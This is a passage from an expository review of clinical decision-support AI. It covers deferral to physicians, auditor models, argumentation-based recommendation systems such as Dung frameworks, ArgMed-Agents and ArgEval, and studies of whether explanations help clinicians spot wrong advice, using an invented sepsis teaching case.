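Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are routine, and the system gets 95% of them right while physicians get 90%. The other 200 are complex, and the system gets 60% of them right while physicians get 75%. The system alone would be right 880 times and the physicians alone 870 times. If the system handles the routine cases and refers the complex ones to physicians, 910 are decided correctly, before counting the cost of the physicians' time. The gain depends on each being better at a different kind of case, so if the system were better at both, deferring to physicians would gain nothing.

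Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 example in which Wilder and his co-workers trained a system to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They focused its training on the cases that pathologists found hardest, and included a procedure for deciding when to ask a pathologist. Ordinary training may spend effort on cases that the pathologist would get right anyway.

Overriding depends on a physician noticing that a recommendation is bad, whereas learning to defer depends on the software estimating its own weaknesses beforehand. That is difficult when the weakness comes from missing information. A sepsis system with no data on fluid lost through the skin may be as confident about a patient who is sweating heavily as it is about other patients. It would then keep the case instead of deferring to a physician, who could see the sweating at the bedside.

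The training also needs many cases in which developers know both the right answer and what clinicians would have decided. For pathology, they can get this by asking several pathologists to read the same slides. Sepsis records show only the treatment given and its result, not what would have happened on another dose. Estimates of clinicians' accuracy can also go out of date. A system trained on experienced consultants' decisions might hand a case to a new doctor who is less likely than the system to get it right. Physicians who see only the cases the system passes on may also lose practice with the rest.

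If the system's decisions in the cases it keeps take effect without a clinician's approval, it is autonomous for those patients. If a physician still has to approve every decision, the reviews use up most of the time the system would have saved, and the physician may overrule it in some cases where its decision was better.

Handing a case to a physician without any advice can also waste useful information. In the complex cases that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, there was no sign that hiding the single recommendation from physicians would have helped, even though the advice was rather poor.

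### Auditor models

An auditor model checks another model's predictions and hides those that look unreliable. The clinician still makes every decision. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston.

The main model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, for use at triage, and which would return within 30 days, for use at discharge. Two of the three auditors estimated whether a prediction was wrong, and the third estimated whether the main model's uncertainty about it was high.

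The clinicians' original decisions came from real records, but Brown and colleagues simulated their responses to the advice. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it was worse than their own assessment. They always accepted a worse prediction for patients who were elderly, took at least five medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it at random 20% of the time.

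The table uses the same scale as the tests of Epic's sepsis models, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The last column shows the range for the three auditors.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
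| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions withheld useful advice at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, but protected clinicians from bad advice at discharge, where they were better than the model. But Vanderbilt was the only site where an auditor produced a better result than both the clinicians and the model, and the improvement over the clinicians was just 0.009. In Boston, clinicians would have done better with no advice. When the team replaced the main model with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time, showing every prediction again worked best.

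The simulation probably overstates how much auditors help, because its clinicians responded to the type of patient and the direction of the prediction but could not judge whether the prediction was sensible. Real physicians have some ability to do so. If we use the earlier sepsis figures and assume that unaided physicians are right 80% of the time, hiding a wrong recommendation raises their chance of being right from 66% to 80%, while hiding a correct one lowers it from 94% to 80%. These effects are almost equal, so the auditor helps only if slightly more than half of the advice it hides is wrong. For example, if a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are correct, an auditor that catches 60 of the 100 errors can hide no more than about 57 of the correct recommendations without making decisions worse overall.

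If physicians caught only 40% of wrong advice instead of 83%, the auditor would help if at least about 23% of the advice it hid was wrong. Auditors are therefore better suited to tasks where clinicians struggle to spot errors, such as plausible but mistaken diagnoses, than to tasks where errors are obvious.

Brown and colleagues also point out that clinicians might start to ignore advice that appears only some of the time, or trust it too much because they know it has passed a check. Changes in the hospital's patients could then make the auditor less reliable without anyone noticing. The simulation could not test this because its clinicians did not learn. More basically, the sepsis physician would need to know whether a blank screen meant that the auditor had hidden a doubtful dose or that the system had lost its connection to the patient's record.

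## How can a system set out the arguments for and against its recommendation?

A physician who sees only "250 ml/h" on the screen can accept or replace the number, but can't say which step of the reasoning he disputes. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, represents a decision as a set of arguments, records the conflicts between them, and calculates which arguments can be accepted given those conflicts. Software built this way can show the arguments for and against a recommendation side by side. The physician can then add a fact that the software lacks and see whether the recommendation still holds. This is also one way to provide the reviewable basis that the FDA expects of exempt software.

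### Which arguments stand

Most of these systems build on the work of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments with a record of which argument attacks which. The definition does not include the content of the arguments. In a diagram, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow from one point to another.

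A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains a reply to every attacker, meaning an argument that attacks the attacker. Dung calls a set admissible if it defends all its members and none of them attacks another. A framework can have several admissible sets, so a system also needs a rule for choosing between them. The most cautious rule gives the grounded extension, which a program can find in three steps:

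1. Accept every argument that has no attackers left.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks, and cross it off as an attacker.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Any argument still on the list stays undecided.

In Dung's notation, *F*(*S*) is the set of all arguments that the set *S* defends. In a finite framework, the program starts from the empty set and applies *F* repeatedly until the result stops growing. The final set is the least fixed point, which is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*.

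### A teaching case

The following example is invented to show the method and is not a guide to treatment. The patient with sepsis has falling blood pressure, and the system holds three arguments:

- **A:** Give fluid to raise her blood pressure.
- **B:** More fluid risks lung oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. (B attacks A.)
- **C:** An ultrasound scan shows that she tolerates fluid. (C attacks B.)

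Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. B was the only argument attacking A, so the program then accepts A too, and the system recommends fluid. In Dung's notation, *F*(∅) = {C} and *F*({C}) = {A, C}, after which the set stops growing.

The physician sees in the chart that the scan took place before the patient received three litres of fluid. He adds this as argument D, which attacks C.

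| Round | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept C, reject B | Accept D, reject C |
| 2 | Accept A | Accept B, reject A |
| Result | A and C stand | B and D stand |

The physician has overridden the recommendation, and the record contains his reason. An ordinary hospital log would show only that he rejected it. With the reason recorded, a reviewer can compare the time of the scan with the fluid chart and decide whether D was correct. The next doctor on shift can also see what would reopen the question. Suppose a new scan, done after the three litres, shows that the patient still tolerates fluid. This result becomes argument E, which attacks B. D is still right about the old scan, so C stays rejected, but B is now rejected too and A is accepted again.

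The program does not check whether any of this is true. If the physician misread the time on the scan, D still defeats C because nobody has answered D. Dung sums up his principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In a hospital, this principle gives considerable power to whoever can add arguments and whoever decides when to stop adding them.

Rejecting A also doesn't tell the team what to do instead. If noradrenaline is the better choice, someone has to enter an argument for it. Suppose the framework then contains "fluid first" and "vasopressor first", each attacking the other. Because both are attacked, the grounded extension contains neither. Dung illustrates this kind of conflict with Richard Nixon, who was probably a pacifist as a Quaker and probably not one as a Republican. A less cautious rule produces preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that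 cannot be enlarged and stay admissible. Here there would be one for each treatment.

Such ties would be common in sepsis, where several treatments can be equally reasonable. An empty answer may describe the evidence accurately, but the team has to treat the patient within the hour. To break the tie, a system needs information about how strong the arguments are or which goals matter most.

### Schemes and critical questions

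Dung's method starts only when someone has written the arguments. Argumentation schemes, which the philosopher Douglas Walton did much to develop, help people write them. A scheme is a reusable pattern of reasoning with blanks to fill in and a list of critical questions that can defeat it. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a scheme for treatment decisions. Clinicians should consider a decision if, given a fact about the patient, it promotes a goal. In the sepsis case, the fact is low blood pressure, the goal is to raise it, and the decision is to give fluid.

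The scheme has four critical questions, and an unfavourable answer to any of them becomes an attacking argument. The answers in this table are invented.

| Critical question | Possible answer for the sepsis patient |
|---|---|
| Is there evidence that the decision promotes the goal? | Her pressure did not rise after the last litre |
| Has the decision caused side effects? | Fluid is collecting in her lungs |
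| Can the decision achieve the goal? | Fluid alone will not maintain her pressure |
| Are there other ways to reach the goal? | Raise the noradrenaline |

None of these questions covers whether the information about the patient is up to date, so the list would not have prompted argument D. A designer could easily add such a question, but only after someone has realised that out-of-date information could be a problem. A scheme helps people remember known objections much more than it helps them find new ones.

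*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) applies the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's pattern of argument to diagnoses written by LLMs. The diagnosis is the claim, and the patient's symptoms and test results are the data. A warrant links the data to the claim, and backing is the medical knowledge that supports the warrant. A qualifier states how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal addresses other possible diagnoses. The method scores several of these parts from 1 to 5, with a penalty for fabricated backing. Requiring a rebuttal makes it harder to present one diagnosis as the only possibility, but the rebuttal could still omit the correct alternative.

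### Preferences and conflicting guidelines

A clinical guideline usually covers one disease, but many patients have several, and the guidelines can contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) addresses these conflicts with ABA+ (assumption-based argumentation with preferences). This method treats "follow this recommendation" as an assumption that other arguments can attack. Preferences reverse any attack that relies on an assumption ranked below its target, so that the target attacks the attacker instead.

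Their first example has two recommendations. One guideline recommends an NSAID, a class of anti-inflammatory drug that includes aspirin, to reduce blood clotting. Another advises against aspirin because it can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut. Suppose aspirin is the only NSAID available. The recommendation for aspirin attacks the warning in every case, but the warning attacks back only if the patient has such bleeding. That gives three possible results:

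- **No bleeding.** Only the recommendation for aspirin attacks, so it stands.
- **Bleeding, and the patient has no preference.** The two attack each other, which leaves two preferred extensions. An extended method, ABA+G, then picks the one that meets the clinician's most important goals. If avoiding bleeding matters more than reducing clotting, the warning wins.
- **Bleeding, and the patient wants aspirin.** The warning now ranks below the recommendation, so its attack reverses and only the recommendation stands.

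In the third case the clinician's goals have no effect, because ABA+G uses them only to choose between the remaining sets, and here only one remains. The software would therefore recommend aspirin to a bleeding patient who insisted on it. Patients can refuse treatment, but a doctor doesn't normally have to prescribe a drug she thinks will do harm. The method's designers decided whose wishes come first when they chose the order of the two steps, and a doctor who saw only the result might not realise this.

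A second example concerns a patient with breast cancer, high blood pressure and a high body temperature. The merged guidelines recommend standard exercise and low-intensity exercise, advise against high-intensity exercise, and forbid all exercise while her temperature is high. She cares most about avoiding high-intensity exercise, which rules out the standard programme and leaves either low-intensity exercise or none. Given the clinician's goals, first to reduce pain and second to avoid raising her blood pressure, ABA+G chooses low-intensity exercise.

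The published working lists reduced pain and fatigue as benefits of the no-exercise plan, although the rules in the same example give it neither benefit. This looks like a mistake, and gentle exercise wins with or without it. More seriously, the method considers only whether a recommendation is for or against an action, not how strong it is. "Must not exercise" therefore counts no more than "should exercise gently", and it loses because pain ranks above body temperature. A doctor would want to know that the final plan went against the strongest warning in the guidelines.

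Čyras and Oliveira prove that their method never recommends two actions recorded as contradictory, and that it always follows the patient's most preferred recommendations if these don't conflict with each other. These proofs guarantee a consistent plan, but it can still be a bad one. Čyras and Oliveira did not test the method with clinicians or patients, and they point out that large practical evaluations are difficult and expensive.

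### From trial evidence to group discussion

John Fox and colleagues (2006) worked on software that helps clinicians construct, exchange and evaluate arguments for and against an option. In Anthony Hunter and Matthew Williams's (2012) method, as Čyras and Oliveira describe it, people extract clinical trial results from guidelines by hand and turn them into arguments that one treatment is better than another. Arguments with conflicting claims count against each other, and the user's preferences about outcomes and types of evidence affect which ones are accepted. If one trial found that a drug saves lives and another found that its rival has fewer side effects, the method shows that the result depends on which of these matters more to the user.

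Pancho Tolchinsky and colleagues applied argumentation to organ transplants in Spain. In their system, as described in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025), two software agents exchange arguments about whether a donated organ is fit for transplant, and a third mediates. The mediator tells the others which moves they can make, decides which arguments are valid, and uses guidelines and past cases to judge how strong they are. It then applies Dung's method to find the winner. Because the system draws on earlier decisions, an argument that proved right for previous organs can count for more. The mediator also has a great deal of control, since an argument it rules out never reaches the final calculation.

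CONSULT, a later project, was designed for patients who manage long-term conditions at home, including people who have had a stroke. It combines the patient's health record, sensor readings, the clinician's input and treatment guidelines, and uses argumentation to resolve conflicts between them. The team translated the guidelines into formal logic by hand. CONSULT treats a preference as an attack on another attack, whereas ABA+ uses the preference to reverse that attack. Federico Castagna and colleagues connected CONSULT to a chatbot, EQRbot, so that patients could ask for the reasons behind a recommendation. The arguments therefore have to make sense to patients with no medical training, who know how they feel but may be unable to judge a claim about drug interactions.

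Shaheen and colleagues wrote rules for an inquiry dialogue, a discussion in which several specialists look for an answer that none of them has at the start. They modelled it on the case conference, where surgeons, oncologists and pathologists discuss a patient with cancer. They drew up 14 requirements, such as equal participation and a way to settle disagreements, from 14 medical papers on how such discussions go wrong.

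Participants take turns in a web application and choose a type of move before they type. They can report the patient's history, propose a diagnosis, give advice or raise a concern. They can also ask for an explanation if they accept a statement but don't see why it is true, a justification if they doubt it, or a clarification if they don't know a term. Someone who disagrees has to ask for a reason or offer one, because there is no "I disagree" button. A recommendation enters the group's shared record only after at least one other participant explicitly agrees to it.

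Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tested the application in two groups of three. Each student had part of the record of an anonymous patient with a thyroid disorder, and each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice. In interviews afterwards, the students said the discussion had been productive and they had learned from each other. Half said they would never ask a colleague for a "justification" because it sounded aggressive, and half wanted a way to agree only in part.

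The students never came into conflict, so the study could not show whether the rules help to resolve conflicts. It also did not test whether the group's recommendations were good. The rules depend on people speaking up. In one of the paper's worked dialogues, an expert thinks a blood test is unnecessary but never formally questions it, and the test stays in the agreed recommendations. A junior doctor in a real case conference might well do the same.

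### When an LLM writes the arguments

Most of the earlier systems needed people to write guidelines or trial results in a form that software could use, which is slow and has to be redone whenever the medicine changes. An LLM can produce arguments about almost any case in seconds. ArgMed-Agents, the system by Hong and colleagues, gives one LLM three roles:

- The **generator** writes an argument for a treatment, using a scheme.
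- The **verifier** asks the scheme's critical questions and answers them. If an answer is unfavourable, the generator writes a new argument that attacks the old one.
- The **reasoner** collects all the arguments and attacks, then runs a solver, an ordinary program that works out which arguments are acceptable.

One published example concerns an 18-year-old woman who needs a drug to prevent migraine and also has essential tremor, an involuntary shaking. The system proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. It then produced two arguments against valproic acid: it can harm the liver and unborn children, and it could worsen her tremor. The solver rejected valproic acid and found the other two drugs equally acceptable.

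Propranolol is a standard drug for both treating essential tremor and preventing migraine, so it is the obvious choice for this patient. The system did not generate an argument using this fact against verapamil, so the solver had no basis for preferring propranolol. The solver handled the arguments it had correctly. A doctor who reads the diagram can add the missing argument, but one who doesn't think of the tremor might assume from the result that the choice makes no difference.

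Hong and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions each from MedQA (US medical licensing questions) and PubMedQA (research questions to answer from an abstract). They compared it with GPT-4 answering directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Method, using GPT-4 | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% |
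| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% |

ArgMed-Agents' gain over chain of thought on PubMedQA is about 13 questions out of 300, which could be chance, but its gain on MedQA is too large for that. ArgMed-Agents could revise its answer over several rounds, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the argumentation. Newer models also do well on such questions without argumentation. In Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.4% of a different set of US licensing questions right. The better reason to use argumentation now is that clinicians can inspect and dispute the result.

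The evidence for that benefit is weak. Hong and colleagues tested the system's explanations by having another LLM predict its decisions from the record of its reasoning. The predictions were right 91% of the time, compared with 73% for chain of thought and 95% for an older system with hand-written rules. This shows that the record makes the decision easy to guess, but not that a doctor would understand the record or find a mistake in it. Hong and colleagues also claim that the explanations increase users' confidence, but their experiments had no human users, and more confidence would be harmful whenever the system was wrong.

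Hong and colleagues also conjecture that the system's reasoning contains an error exactly when the solver finds no acceptable treatment, which would let the system detect its own failures. In their data, they could identify a reasoning error in only 63% of the cases where the solver found none. An empty result is still a useful warning, but a wrong treatment that the solver accepts is more dangerous to patients, and the paper does not report how often that happened.

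### Scores, and who may change them

Dung's method either accepts an argument, rejects it or leaves it undecided, but doctors usually think that some reasons are stronger than others. ArgEval, which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built for treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, uses numbers. Arguments can support each other as well as attack, and each has a base score from 0 to 1. The program combines several attackers with scores *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on into one attack strength:

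*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

It combines the supporters into a support strength *s* in the same way. If the attack is stronger, the argument's final strength is base × (1 − (*a* − *s*)). If the support is stronger, it is base + (1 − base) × (*s* − *a*). If they are equal, the final strength is the base score.

Suppose giving fluid in the teaching case has a base score of 0.5, and the patient's falling blood pressure supports it with a score of 0.6. The risk of lung oedema (B) scores 0.7, the scan (C) 0.8 and the physician's objection to the scan (D) 0.9. These numbers are also invented. Without D, the scan reduces B to 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.14, and the final score for fluid is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.14) = 0.73. With D, the scan's score falls to 0.08, B rises to 0.644, and the final score for fluid is 0.478.

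If the system recommends any option that scores above 0.5, D has changed the recommendation. But if B had started at 0.6 instead of 0.7, fluid would have ended at 0.524 and the system would still have recommended it. So a small difference in one score can change the recommendation, and in ArgEval an LLM estimates the scores. A physician can see that the risk of oedema scored 0.7, but would find it hard to say why it should be 0.6.

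ArgEval draws on the same set of general arguments for every patient. To build the set, an LLM reads the clinical guidelines, lists the treatment options, and writes arguments about each one, with the conditions under which they apply. For example, one argument against an option applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain with an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of how well they can look after themselves. For a new patient, the program keeps the arguments whose conditions the patient meets and calculates the result from them.

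Dejl and colleagues report that ArgEval recommended treatments about as well as an LLM that reasons step by step, while using much less computation. ArgEval's arguments go at most two levels deep, enough for an objection and a reply to it. Argument D is a reply to a reply, so the software would not produce it unaided.

Because the arguments are shared between patients, a correction can also apply to future patients. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, and in one case study a correction prompted by a single patient substantially improved the system's results. In the sepsis case, the physician could add a general rule that a scan counts only if it took place after the most recent fluid, so that the software would stop repeating the mistake. But if his rule were wrong, it would also affect other doctors' patients, and those doctors might not know about the change. An ordinary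 override needs only the authority to treat one patient, but a hospital that allowed changes to the shared arguments would have to decide who can make them and who checks them.

### Evidence without a verdict

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the user. The sepsis physician might enter his own plan of 100 ml/h, see the evidence for and against it, and then do the same for 250 ml/h, without first having to agree or disagree with a recommendation from the system.

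Dejl and colleagues describe ArgEval as being in the spirit of Miller's proposal because it covers a range of options instead of a single yes-or-no question. But ArgEval still gives each option a final score, and a busy doctor could easily treat the highest-scoring option as the answer. Software that followed the proposal more strictly would show the arguments without the scores.

If a system makes no recommendation and only shows the evidence for and against options a physician asks about, the physician may never see the evidence for the best treatment if they don't ask about it. Reading both sides of several options also takes longer than reading one recommended dose. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a few options did no better than those who saw one recommendation. This is only indirect evidence, because the display offered a choice of treatments without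 a full case for and against each. Whoever selects the evidence can also favour one option, so a system that makes no recommendation isn't necessarily neutral.

### Do the arguments reflect what produced the answer?

When an LLM explains its answer in ordinary prose, the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Dejl and colleagues cite research that found chain-of-thought explanations can leave out factors that affected the result. Their system avoids part of this problem because it uses a fixed calculation to get the recommendation from the arguments and their scores. Anyone can therefore change an argument and see exactly what difference it makes.

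But the calculation explains only the last step. It is still just as hard to know why the LLM wrote those arguments, or why it scored one at 0.7 and another at 0.4. If its training had left it with a tendency to favour fluid, it might write three detailed arguments for fluid and one vague argument against, and the calculation would then produce a biased recommendation. ArgMed-Agents has a similar weakness because the same model writes and checks the arguments, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both steps.

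Developers can test for some of this by changing a detail that no argument mentions, such as the patient's insurance, and checking whether the arguments or their scores change. If they do, something outside the diagram is influencing the recommendation. Missing information is harder to test for. The LLM is unlikely to write an argument about something the record leaves out, such as fluid lost through the skin, and the diagram will look complete without one.

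How the arguments are worded also matters, even if every argument is true. Cheng and colleagues asked people who reported medical training to answer licensing questions, read an LLM's analysis and then answer again. Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases on average, sometimes when the LLM's answer was right. One participant abandoned a correct answer because of the analysis's emphasis on earwax as a possible cause of hearing loss, although the patient in the question could hear well.

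## Do reasons, explanations and warnings help clinicians judge the advice?

A developer can add reasons to a recommendation, or a warning that it may be wrong. Some researchers ask clinicians whether they like or trust these additions, and others measure how much the additions change decisions. Fewer test whether clinicians get better at telling right advice from wrong, which matters most to the patient.

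An explanation can be popular and persuasive without helping clinicians tell right advice from wrong. In the experiment that displayed separate advice for each type of data, the fuller display, which included explanations, led participants to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

### What doctors think of arguments

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to rate explanations for ten real cases of transient loss of consciousness (blacking out). The doctor has to decide whether the patient had an epileptic seizure, a syncope (a faint) or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The symptoms have often gone by the time a doctor sees the patient, so the diagnosis may depend on several weak clues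 and on ruling out the alternatives, which makes these cases a good test of argumentative explanations.

The researchers used a statistical model to predict the diagnosis and fitted the facts behind each prediction into three sentence templates. With invented details, the results would look like this:

- **Feature-based:** Because the patient bit her tongue and was confused afterwards, she most likely had an epileptic seizure.
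- **Counterfactual:** If she had felt dizzy on standing and recovered at once, she would most likely have had a syncope.
- **Exclusion:** Because she was lying down and did not turn pale, syncope can most likely be ruled out.

The physicians rated the feature-based arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They thought none of the three types was very complete, and most said they would not use any of them to explain a case to a colleague.

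In interviews, participants said they did not know whether to trust the explanations because nobody had told them how reliable these were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous. Some wanted additions such as graphics or statistics, while others worried about having too much to read. One suggestion was to give less experienced doctors more detail.

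Before seeing the software's arguments, the physicians wrote their own. Most often they argued that the case was typical of its diagnosis, and next most often they ruled out the other diagnoses. Yet they gave low scores to the software's arguments that ruled out other diagnoses. They may have objected less to this type of argument than to how little the software's arguments contained, since each used only two facts, while the physicians often combined several kinds of reason.

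The feature-based arguments could also hide the model's reliance on irrelevant facts, and the ratings could not reveal this. The software identified the two facts that most influenced the prediction, but the researchers replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis. The replacements make an argument sound more sensible, but a doctor would need to know when the model relied on something irrelevant to catch a bad prediction.

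All eight physicians reached the correct diagnosis on their own in eight of the ten cases, so they needed little help. Liedeker and colleagues recorded the physicians' opinions of the arguments but did not test whether the arguments helped them reject a wrong diagnosis.

Liedeker and colleagues describe an older study in which clinicians sometimes preferred fewer explanations, and text over graphics. In that study, Grando and colleagues (2013) used argumentation schemes and critical questions to explain why patients had responded unexpectedly to treatment. They compared the results with those of an earlier version that gave fewer explanations, then asked clinicians which presentation they preferred. Systems that display a diagram of every argument and attack fit poorly with those preferences, although the display a doctor prefers is not necessarily the one that helps most with spotting errors.

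Preferences also differ between groups. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise found counterfactual explanations better than two alternatives for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The German physicians preferred the feature-based arguments to the counterfactual ones. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, one of which was a survey of clinicians' opinions.

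### What doctors look at

Eye movements give a more direct record of whether doctors use an explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from gaze-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the 38 physicians in Festor and colleagues' intensive care simulation. The screen showed the recommended doses with four explanations: examples from the training data, the difference in estimated value between treatments, predicted mortality, and the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation.

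The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. The researchers attribute nearly all the extra attention to the recommendation itself. Explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. One might expect a clearer difference if explanations helped doctors to reject unsafe advice.

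With only 19 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The higher figure, 94, is a quarter more than 75, and that difference would matter if it held up in a larger group. The study gives no good evidence that explanations helped the physicians reject unsafe doses, but it doesn't show that the explanations were useless either.

The unsafe doses may also have been so extreme that physicians could reject them without an explanation. On average, the physicians' final vasopressor doses were 0.30 mcg/kg/min away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. Explanations would be more useful for errors that look plausible, and this experiment had few, if any.

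The physicians may have concentrated less on the AI's output than on the patient, the monitor or the chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and these physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, compared with 12 while looking at the other three. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Their ratings for each type of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

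The earlier prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues had already cast doubt on such ratings, because how useful a doctor said the explanations were did not predict how closely that doctor followed the AI's suggestions. For some patients, doctors saw a plain AI suggestion, and for others a suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient data had influenced it most. The explained suggestions changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 85 ml/h, close to the 90 ml/h for plain ones, and the change in vasopressor dose was the same for both.

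Adding the explanation made almost no difference to how much doctors changed their prescriptions. The experiment could not show whether it improved their decisions, because nobody knew the right doses. The average change could stay the same even if an explanation led doctors to follow more good advice and less bad advice.

Some of the doctors said the factors in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here, similar to the "mysterious oracle dilemma", because the unfamiliar patterns that make an AI system valuable can also make its reasons unconvincing. Doctors who judge an explanation by how familiar it sounds may reject a useful discovery and accept an ordinary mistake.

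### Reasons attached to wrong advice

A better test gives clinicians wrong advice and checks whether the reasons help them catch it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they did. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) in nine written cases. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

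According to pslhub (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% from its unaided level when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw this could have worked out that the model was responding to signs of old age instead of disease. But a highlighted area of an image shows only where the model detected something, and the clinician has to work out what it detected and why that matters. A written argument might make the same mistake easier to see, because few doctors would accept thin bones as evidence of pneumonia.

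Other studies of explanations have had similar results. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases, with correct or incorrect recommendations and various forms of explanation. Five specialists had decided in advance which drugs were good and bad choices. According to Nagendran and colleagues, a study of this kind in psychiatry found that explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad recommendations. In a study described in the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when explanations were added, but this further increase could be due to chance.

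Most of this work predates LLMs that can write out their reasoning in full. The 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is more current, although it used GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The researchers conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify its errors.

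The rates at which the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 do not support that conclusion very well:

| What GPT-4 showed | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

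Seeing GPT-4's full reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to agree with its wrong diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. Many may have known the diagnosis already, but there is no sign that they used the reasoning to reject bad answers.

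Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when it simply gave a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. The results still favoured it in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. With only 20 cases, each rate for wrong advice depends on a few patients, so step-by-step reasoning could still have a modest effect on how often clinicians catch errors.

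The poor results for the ranked list are relevant to systems that show arguments about several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing. They support this with earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams of a problem's possible causes. An argument diagram with three treatments and a dozen reasons could have the same effect on the sepsis physician if it left out the best treatment.

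### A traffic light for advice

A warning can tell clinicians how reliable a system is, as the German physicians had wanted to know, without explaining its recommendation. Even general figures can change what clinicians do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians who saw figures for the AI's performance ordered confirmatory tests for 45% of patients without strep throat, compared with 30% when they had the Centor score, a standard checklist. The AI's advice was correct in every case, so their extra caution led to more tests without catching any AI errors.

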